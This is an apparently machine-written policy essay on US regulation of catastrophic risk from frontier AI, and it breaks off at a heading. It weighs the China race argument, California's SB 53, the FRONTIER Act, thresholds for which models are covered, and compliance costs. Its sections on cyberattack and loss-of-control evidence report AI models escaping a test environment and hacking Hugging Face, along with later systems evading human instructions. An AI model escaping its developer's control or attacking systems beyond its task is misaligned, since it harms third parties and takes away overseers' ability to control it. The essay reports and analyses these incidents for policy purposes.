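# Regulating catastrophic risk from frontier AI without losing ground to China or restricting speech

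## The argument and its three aims

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on broad collections of data and sell them for writing, programming, research and many other uses. Most US laws on the subject define these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train one, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A company that trains a frontier model and has revenue above a set amount, usually $500 million a year, is a large frontier developer and has the most extensive duties. The laws address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of mass death or very large damage from a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make.

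Americans who argue about laws on catastrophic AI risk tend to have three aims. They want the laws to make a catastrophe less likely, leave US developers ahead of Chinese ones, and avoid restricting speech, both what companies publish and what their models write. Sebastian Mallaby described similar aims in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026). He said American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and he thinks these goals partly conflict. The same difficulty arises when the aim is to protect free speech rather than to calm the public.

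### The five premises

Many politicians, companies and scholars draw from these aims an argument against heavy regulation. They mostly state it a piece at a time. In full it has five premises:

1. Frontier models pose catastrophic risks that justify binding rules.
2. Rules slow the developers they bind.
3. The US lead is small enough to lose, and China will not put a like burden on its own developers.
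4. Losing the lead would be worse than the risk a rule removes.
5. Rules on models restrict speech, or give officials power over it.

The conclusion is that only light, speech-neutral rules are acceptable. A speech-neutral rule takes no position on what a model may say.

The China half of the argument consists of premises 2, 3 and 4, and it needs all three. A rule's drag is how much it slows a developer, whether through expense, staff time, delay or abandoned projects. If a rule has no drag, the size of the lead does not matter. A rule that delays a developer by two weeks uses up half of a one-month lead but very little of a two-year lead.

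Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *r* and raises the chance of losing the lead by *q*, and let *C* and *L* be the harms of the catastrophe and of losing the lead. Speech aside, the rule is worth having when *r* × *C* is greater than *q* × *L*. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about *q*, and premise 4 is the claim that *q* × *L* is greater. The comparison doesn't favour light rules as such, since a heavy rule that removes a lot of risk could easily pass it. To conclude that only light rules are worth having, a defender of the argument has to add that drag grows faster than safety as rules get heavier, which may be true but needs its own evidence.

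The two harms also overlap. Losing the lead makes a catastrophe more likely if Chinese developers would take less care than American ones, but fighting to keep the lead makes one more likely if the race makes everyone careless. Premise 4 is therefore probably the hardest of the five to test.

A court can strike down a rule under the First Amendment even if the rule would make the country much safer, although judges do consider how strong the government's reason is. For example, a duty to report an accident and a duty to stop a model from discussing virology might reduce risk by the same amount, but a court might uphold the first and strike down the second.

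### Who makes the argument

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, summarized most of the position at a Senate hearing in May 2025, when he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, had announced the hearing by urging Americans to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said at the same hearing that "we want to win against China". The legal scholar Gilad Abiri collected these remarks and many others, from both parties, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). OpenAI warned the government in a 2025 submission of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google asked for federal law to displace state laws on frontier models.

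The fullest official version of the argument is the White House's *National Policy Framework Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations sent to Congress that March. Its seven parts cover children, communities, creators' rights, free speech, innovation, the workforce, and the division of power between the federal government and the states. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones". It asks Congress to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely instead on existing regulators and industry-led standards. It would bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. It also wants Congress to stop federal officials from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons.

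The document, which is not binding, makes one recommendation on catastrophic risk. It says Congress should ensure that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand frontier models and that they plan for the dangers in consultation with developers. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observed that frontier risks are not a major focus of the document. It also read the section on state law as a sign that the administration wants Congress to bar states from regulating AI development without regulating it at the federal level. If that reading is right, there could be no national standard for catastrophic risk.

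President Donald Trump has made the argument more bluntly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He said some regulation was necessary but did not name any, and suggested that winning would help with the risks. Amodei had also asked for outside audits and international guardrails. Trump responded that the president's own high IQ was a sufficient guardrail, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

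By November Trump sounded more open to regulation. In an interview shortly after his party lost both houses of Congress, he said he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards and added, "I don't mind guardrails" (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). His condition was that regulation must not drop the country into "a deep second position" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He claimed that China places no such limits on its own companies. Eleven days later, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that need careful management, then told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if he means light guardrails,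 but he has not named a rule he would accept.

These remarks rely heavily on premises 2 and 3 and very little on premise 1. Somebody who thinks the danger is a hoax can reject safety rules without mentioning China, because a rule that removes no risk is not worth even a small burden. The China argument is needed only for people who take the danger seriously, as Altman and Amodei say they do.

Premise 3 makes a factual claim about China's conduct, and Trump's version of it is too strong. Abiri notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments and the filing of algorithms with the state. Whether these rules impose a *like* burden is a separate question. Beijing has also shown some interest in limits. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control at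 the Shenzhen talks.

The two governments have made small agreements on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports an agreement to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Two days before that agreement, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" in his talks with Xi and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed in November that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. As these outlets describe them, neither agreement puts a duty on companies that train frontier models, so neither weakens premise 3 much.

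### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety oversight to win the race. He argues that this policy fails even if national security is the only goal, and that it makes sense only under three assumptions.

The durable lead assumption is that a short period of fast, unregulated development gives a lasting advantage. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast for the advantage to last, noting that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure comes from a 2025 Stanford report, which is old for this field.

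The low drag assumption is that removing rules makes developers faster. Abiri answers that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules, and that unclear liability can paralyse them. Abiri acknowledges that much of the supporting research concerns environmental regulation. Evidence about car makers and emissions standards is suggestive at best for an industry in which a few months may decide who is ahead.

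The net strategic benefit assumption is that racing makes the country safer on balance. Abiri identifies the main dangers as cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, biological weapons within reach of small groups in the medium term, and systems that nobody can control in the long term. Abiri argues that deregulation makes each of these worse, both for the country that deregulates and for its rivals.

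The first of these assumptions makes premise 3 harder to defend. The China argument requires a US lead fragile enough that a safety rule could lose it, yet solid enough to be worth protecting. If Chinese developers catch up within months whatever Washington does, dropping a rule achieves very little. But a lead can last for years, even if each advance is soon matched, as long as the leader keeps making new ones. In that case, a rule that slowed new advances would be the thing to worry about. Which account is right depends on what keeps the United States ahead.

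Abiri's case has two limits. He argues against abandoning oversight, so a person could accept everything he writes and still prefer a light rule to a heavy one. Also, none of the three assumptions concerns speech, so his case does not affect premise 5.

### Kinds of rule, from lightest to heaviest

The conclusion of the argument turns on the word "light", which people use loosely. Legislators have six main kinds of rule to choose from.

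The lightest requirement is to publish a safety framework, the developer's own written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The company decides what goes into it, and complying mostly takes staff time. The next lightest is incident reporting, which requires a developer to tell a public body when something has gone seriously wrong. Because the report comes after the event, it doesn't delay any release.

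An outside audit goes further by requiring the developer to open its records to an independent assessor, who checks whether the developer does what it promised. Pre-release access lets a government body or outside evaluator test a model before the public gets it. One candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests AI models. Pre-release access can delay a launch even when the testers find no problems, because testing takes time.

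A duty of care with liability obliges a developer to take reasonable precautions against harm and to pay if it does not. Senator Marsha Blackburn included a duty of care for AI developers in her draft TRUMP AI AMERICA Act, released two days before the White House framework, and CSET expected intense pushback from industry. Such a duty adds no formal step before release, but its cost is hard to predict, and a nervous company may well delay a release on its own.

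The heaviest measure is a power to block release. One form is a ban that a court enforces. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of its RAISE Act that prohibited the release of any frontier model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Another form is a licence that a company must obtain before it launches anything. Chinese regulators proposed a blanket licence for generative AI in 2023 but dropped it from the final rules.

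This ranking by how much each rule slows developers is rough, since vague liability could easily slow a company more than a quick and competent test. The ranking changes when the concern is speech. A duty to publish slows a developer least, but it compels the company to speak, and lawyers challenge such requirements under the First Amendment. A confidential test doesn't require anyone to say anything in public. The rule that slows developers least can therefore differ from the one that interferes least with speech.

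### California's SB 53

The main American example in force, California's SB 53, combines the two lightest kinds of regulation, publication and reporting duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training began, yearly outside audits, and incident reports within 72 hours. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and SB 53 was written to put the group's June 2025 report into law.

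The duties and deadlines below come from the official analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

| Duty | Who carries it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Before release or at the same time |
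| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from the company's internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report a critical safety incident to the same office | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |
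| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | All frontier developers; large ones also run an anonymous internal channel | Monthly updates to the person who reported |

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers may redact passages that would expose trade secrets, weaken cybersecurity or endanger public safety or national security, but must keep the full text for five years. Redaction gives the US lead some protection, since Chinese competitors can read whatever is published.

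The law requires a large developer to publish a plan explaining how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. The developer must then follow that plan. Because the law sets no safety standard of its own, the company in effect writes the rule and the state enforces it. This keeps the burden on developers low, but it has an obvious weakness, which is that a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

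The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Whistleblowers can sue separately for damages and legal fees. The law firm Latham & Watkins called the penalties steep in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). But for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

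Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident, and so must be reported, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a frontier model, the theft would ordinarily not have to be reported, which is an odd gap for anyone whose main worry is China.

Legislators made SB 53 less burdensome as they amended it. They removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee's analysts called the result "very light-touch". Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended further, though some of these groups may not have had time to react to the last changes.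 The White House would object to even a lighter version, because SB 53 is a state law about AI development and the March framework would leave states no power to pass such laws.

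## What counts as catastrophic risk, and how strong the evidence is

Premise 1 is that frontier models pose catastrophic risks that justify binding rules. Legislators use "catastrophic" more narrowly than most people do, so a person can think AI does a lot of harm every day and still doubt it will cause a catastrophe in the legal sense.

### The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the things on a short list in the statute. The Future of Privacy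 Forum presents the size of the harm and the model's conduct as alternatives, but the statute requires both.

California Republican Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a very similar definition. The table compares its July 2026 text with SB 53.

| Element | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | The same, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count |
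| Weapons pathway | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing any of these weapons or a cyber weapon |
| Autonomy pathway | A cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | The same conduct, without meaningful human oversight or intervention |
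| Control pathway | The model evades the control of its developer or user | The same |
| When a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |

Both texts exclude information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. They also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

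The change in the weapons pathway could matter a good deal. SB 53 counts a model's help only if it is as good as an expert's. The FRONTIER Act counts even quite basic help, as long as the public can't get it elsewhere. That condition may give developers a defense, even though the test seems stricter overall. If a free open-weight model already offers the same help, a company could argue that the help is publicly available and that its own model therefore adds no catastrophic risk. The exclusion for public information disregards what other foundation models can provide, so it doesn't allow that argument, but the weapons pathway has no such limit.

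Most harms that people associate with AI fall outside both definitions. A biased hiring model may treat thousands of applicants unfairly, but it kills nobody and does nothing on the list. A chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm may do terrible harm to one family, but this falls far below the threshold of 50 people. Fraud can count, because theft by false pretence is on the list, but only if the model acts without meaningful oversight and takes more than $1 billion in one incident. Legislators can deal with these harms in other laws.

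European law covers more kinds of harm than US bills do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules up to June 2026 from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that every current US bill relies on high thresholds for deaths or damage. The European Union also includes large-scale manipulation, rights violations, infrastructure disruption and environmental harm. The narrower American definition has an advantage for anyone worried about speech, because it gives officials no reason to decide what counts as manipulation.

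### Three hard cases

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to shut down a city's hospital computers, and 60 patients die because treatment comes too late. Whether this is a catastrophe under SB 53 depends on how closely the gang supervised the model. If it gave one instruction and the model did the rest, the autonomy pathway probably applies. If gang members directed each step, there was meaningful human oversight, and the 60 deaths would ordinarily not count. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover both versions because it includes help with a cyber weapon, although its list of definitions does not explain that term. If nobody died but the hospitals lost $1 billion in income, a court would have to decide whether lost income is lost property.

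Small harms that add up are harder to fit into the legal definitions. A model that stole $1,000 from each of two million people would take $2 billion, twice the threshold. But the harm has to arise from a single incident, and neither text explains whether a long campaign of thefts counts as one. Slow damage, such as a gradual loss of trust in online information, is not covered. That is a defensible choice for a law about sudden disasters, but a country could suffer very large losses from AI that the law would not count as catastrophic.

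AI models have already acted without instruction. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited.

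The conduct matches two pathways in SB 53, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover it. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt, and nobody was. The FRONTIER Act does not require that anyone be hurt. The incident was reportable under the EU AI Act, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) warned that future ones may not be.

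California's condition seems like a mistake even for people who want light rules. Reporting an escape that hurts nobody takes little effort, and officials can learn about a problem from the report before anyone dies from it.

### Which models the laws cover

The compute threshold was a further obstacle to applying SB 53 to the Hugging Face attack. Both texts cover only models trained with more than the usual 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation.

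Training compute appeals to legislators because a company can estimate it before training starts, and so knows early which duties it will have. Regulators can also use it without judging what a model might say or do. But the danger depends on what the trained model can do, which compute does not measure directly.

A model's capability can diverge widely from the amount of compute used to train it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026). He attributed this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms.

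"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. But the framework needs to cover only its frontier models, and a smaller Claude model needs no transparency report, however capable it is.

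The gap will widen if training keeps getting more efficient. Nesov supposes, for the sake of argument, that a model needs 3 × 10^26 operations and that better methods then cut the requirement to a third. A developer could then build an equally capable and equally dangerous model with 10^26 operations, just outside the law, which covers only models trained with more than that. Another improvement of the same size would cut the requirement to about 3 × 10^25.

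Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a model exceeds the threshold, because laboratories usually keep secret how much compute they use in training, for competitive reasons. Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 models, a mid-sized Claude series, used about three times the threshold in their initial training, then lowered the guess after Anthropic's disclosure.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish acknowledged that this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving. A lower threshold would still go out of date, but California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature can then adopt them.

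The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is the wrong direction, because advances in algorithmic efficiency, which the official would have to consider, are a reason to lower it.

Revenue thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, and an accountant can check them. SB 53's threshold is $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act's is more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the last three years. This would cover a well-funded company that spends heavily before it sells much, which SB 53 would treat as small. A company with no product and almost no revenue would still fall below both thresholds, however dangerous its model.

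Spending thresholds can become outdated as quickly as compute thresholds. The FRONTIER Act also has a category for "very large" developers, who must have spent at least $10 billion over three years. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money presumably pays for serving customers and would not count as development.

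A capability threshold would apply to what a model can do, which comes closest to the actual concern. Some developers already name dangerous capabilities in advance, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. But nobody knows whether a model has crossed such a threshold until someone tests it, and the test may be flawed.

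Kaplan's article contains some evidence on how much a single measure can miss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on pretraining but scored 137 against o3's 149. These figures are stronger evidence against using pretraining loss as a threshold than against using total compute, since SB 53 already counts the operations used in reinforcement learning. Kaplan proposes combining tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

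Regulators should probably use compute or spending to decide which developers have to run tests, and the test results to decide what else those developers have to do. Compute and spending are easy to measure, and catching a few harmless models does little damage if the only consequence is a test.

### The evidence on biological weapons

The main worry about biology is that a model could give novices abilities that only trained people have now. Researchers can't test this by asking people to make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum describes a substitute in which novices simulate the main steps, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps, which researchers call uplift.

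A finding of "no significant difference" between novices with and without a model is weak evidence of safety, especially when success is rare in both groups. Suppose 4 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 8 of 100 succeed with it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but a gap of four people in groups of this size could easily be chance. A much larger study might settle the matter, but the developer might have replaced the model by the time researchers had recruited everyone.

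Simulations also leave out the failures, shortages and fear of arrest that real attackers would face, which makes the simulated result look too high. But real attackers might be more motivated than volunteers and have months to work, which would make the result look too low. Nobody can say with confidence which effect is larger. The control group needs internet access for the study to measure what the model adds to public information, which is close to what SB 53 covers. Without that access, the study exaggerates the model's contribution.

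Controlled studies can show that a model makes some steps of an attack easier, but not how likely an attack is. The likelihood also depends on how many people want to carry one out, which no test of a model can measure.

### The evidence on cyberattacks

Some evidence of cyberattack risk comes from real software. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, this led the White House, which had consistently opposed regulation, to briefly consider a government review of the most capable models before release. Its June order made the arrangement voluntary. CAISI, which already evaluated Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On June 12 the government also used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing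 Mythos and Fable.

The reaction is some evidence of the danger, because these officials had strong political reasons to play it down and still restricted a leading American product. But a vulnerability leads to catastrophe only if an attacker turns it into a working attack on a system that matters, and a defender with the same model can find and repair the flaw first. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how quickly hospitals, utilities and others install repairs, which has little to do with the model.

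The Hugging Face attack provides some of the missing evidence, since OpenAI's models got into a real company's systems without anyone directing them to. Booth notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about what might have happened. We also can't tell from one attack how often models would succeed against better-defended targets.

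### The evidence on loss of control

The same incident is the best public evidence on loss of control. Booth reports that observers called it the first real case of something researchers had long feared. *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a series of disclosures by AI companies later that year about systems that appeared to evade human instructions. Industry critics counter that the companies' own security lapses caused many of these events, including the hacks of outside websites.

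The critics are probably right about many of the cases, but that isn't an argument against regulation. A chemical plant that leaks because somebody left a valve open is still dangerous, and careless operators are one of the main reasons for safety rules. The criticism does undermine a more dramatic reading, in which the models had aims of their own and set out to pursue them. A model trained to complete tasks may break out of a test because that is a way to complete the task. Legislators don't need to settle which account is correct, because the hacked company suffers the same damage either way.

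A longer-term concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can supervise. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The available measurements are hard to interpret. Radar Digital reports that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that pretraining loss at OpenAI had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Capability tests showed no equivalent acceleration, and researchers disagree about why.

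METR also examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so the public has to take the conclusions largely on trust. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it.

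### What sceptics can say, and the reply

A sceptic can accept every incident above and still reject premise 1. Few catastrophes have occurred despite years of warnings, and the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The evidence for worse outcomes comes mostly from tests, and people who do well in a simulation may fail in practice. AI companies also have some interest in describing their products as frighteningly powerful. The sceptic concludes that legislators should wait for harm to occur and then regulate its cause, as they have done with many other technologies.

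If sceptics are right that there has been no catastrophe in the legal sense in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is some evidence that the risk is low, but weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 20 percent every year, there would have been about a 41 percent chance of four years without one (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41). A record this short can't distinguish a very small risk from an intolerable one. It is even less informative about current models, because the early ones were much weaker.

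A test can exaggerate the danger, but it can also miss an ability that users discover later. OpenAI's exercise was supposed to measure hacking in a contained setting, but it ended with an attack on another company, which makes it hard to dismiss laboratory results as irrelevant to the real world.

Waiting for harm before regulating works well when the first accidents are small. Regulators could learn from early car crashes because each one killed only a few people. If the first serious accident with a frontier model could kill thousands, rules written afterwards would come too late to save them. A stronger sceptical argument is that so much uncertainty makes it hard to know which rule would help. A strict rule based on a mistaken idea of the danger could be expensive without preventing any harm.

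### Why developers don't bear the whole harm

Even a large risk would not justify regulation if developers had sufficient reason to reduce it themselves. They have some reason, since an accident can ruin a company's reputation and drive away its customers. The California legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

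A developer receives the income from a model, while strangers bear much of the risk. Hugging Face, for example, was not a party to OpenAI's test. Victims can sue, but the developer pays for the full harm only if they prove their case and it can afford the damages. Let *H* be the harm, *A* the most the developer could pay before going bankrupt, and *k* the chance that the victims win. The developer's expected payment after a catastrophe is *k* times the smaller of *H* and *A*.

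Suppose a catastrophe does $100 billion of damage, the company that caused it can pay at most $40 billion, and there is a 50 percent chance that a court holds the company responsible. Its expected liability is $20 billion, so if it considered only that, it would spend on precautions as if the catastrophe were a fifth of its real size. These numbers are hypothetical, and a very rich company would face a larger share of the damage. But the shortfall grows with the size of the disaster, so private incentives are weakest for the accidents that these laws address.

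Developers also know much more about the danger than anyone else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and proposes to publish measurements and admit outside evaluators. But METR's experience showed that voluntary openness has a limit. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is reasonable for a company, and someone worried about China would want the same, but it leaves the public unable to check the most important evidence.

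A duty to report confidentially to a public body would address much of this problem without revealing anything to competitors. The case for this duty is strong even if catastrophe is unlikely, because officials need the evidence to find out how unlikely it is. A power to block releases is harder to justify, because officials would have to tell dangerous models from safe ones, and the available tests still do that poorly.

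## How much safety rules cost and delay developers

A confidential incident report might take a few people a few days to write, while a power to block releases could keep a finished model off the market for months. Almost any rule slows a developer a little, so premise 2 is true in a weak sense. But the China argument depends on the stronger claim that the rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.

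### Four kinds of drag

Direct spending on testers, auditors, lawyers and computing time for tests is the easiest burden to measure. Compliance also takes staff attention, which is often scarcer than money because a company can't quickly hire more people who know how to train the best models. Calendar delay is the time finished work spends waiting for a test or a decision. Finally, a company may never attempt some projects because it expects trouble with the rules.

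Most published estimates start with direct spending, because companies keep accounts of it. An estimate can be accurate about that spending and still miss most of the burden on developers, because nobody tracks the projects that never started.

### What testing costs

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) puts the cost of mandatory testing before release at less than 0.5 percent of what a company spends on training. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, the group's analyst Claudia Wilson (2024) calculated that a high-quality set of tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million Google spent training Gemini and 0.3 percent of the $78 million OpenAI spent training GPT-4. These figures leave out legal advice, the wait for results and the cost of fixing whatever the tests find.

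The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), used much larger numbers. He estimated that METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo Research, a similar nonprofit, spends $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work, which is at most 0.1 percent of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, so he settled on 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, the demands he expected next.

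Wilson and Alexander reach similar percentages from testing budgets that differ a hundredfold, because their training costs differ by at least as much, so we should be cautious about both percentages. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, estimates that training programmes in 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars and projects one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027. Alexander's $25 million testing budget would be 5 percent of a $500 million training run, even before the tenfold correction.

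But comparing the cost of testing with the cost of one training run overstates the burden, because a large developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and many smaller models. By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it just under $10 billion from July to September 2026, which is a yearly rate of almost $40 billion. Even $250 million a year for testing would be less than 1 percent of that. The largest developers also test their models voluntarily, so a legal duty to test adds less than the full cost of testing.

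Cost is therefore unlikely to slow the richest companies. But a company with revenue just above SB 53's $500 million threshold could easily afford Wilson's $235,000 but not $250 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the working group report behind SB 53, recommends matching obligations to the risk and to the company's resources.

### From lost compute to lost days

Alexander starts from a tenfold US advantage over China in compute. If rules raise the cost of training by 2 percent, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times (10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8). It's hard to judge how much this seemingly small difference matters without knowing how much time it represents.

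*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six every year.

Suppose a rule costs a developer 2 percent of its compute. The developer gets back to where it would have been once its algorithms have become 2 percent more efficient. In *t* years they become 6^*t* times as efficient, so the wait is the *t* for which 6^*t* = 1.02. In days, that is:

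365 × ln 1.02 / ln 6 ≈ 4

Alexander's own rule of thumb is that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, which makes the same loss equal to three to six days.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to work out how capability grows with compute for only three families of Meta's Llama models, and their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold from an older study. The table shows how the answer changes with the figure used.

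| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Delay from losing 2 percent of compute | Delay from losing 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10 days | 50 days |
| Sixfold | 4 days | 19 days |
| Fiftyfold | 2 days | 9 days |

Even if algorithms did not improve, a growing supply of chips could make up the loss. The same report found that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a sixfold gain from algorithms, that growth shortens the delay caused by a 2 percent loss to about two days.

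The delay also doesn't grow from year to year. A developer that uses the 2 percent of compute to comply on every model stays about four days behind where it would have been, but only if the rule doesn't also slow research.

### Krishnan's reply

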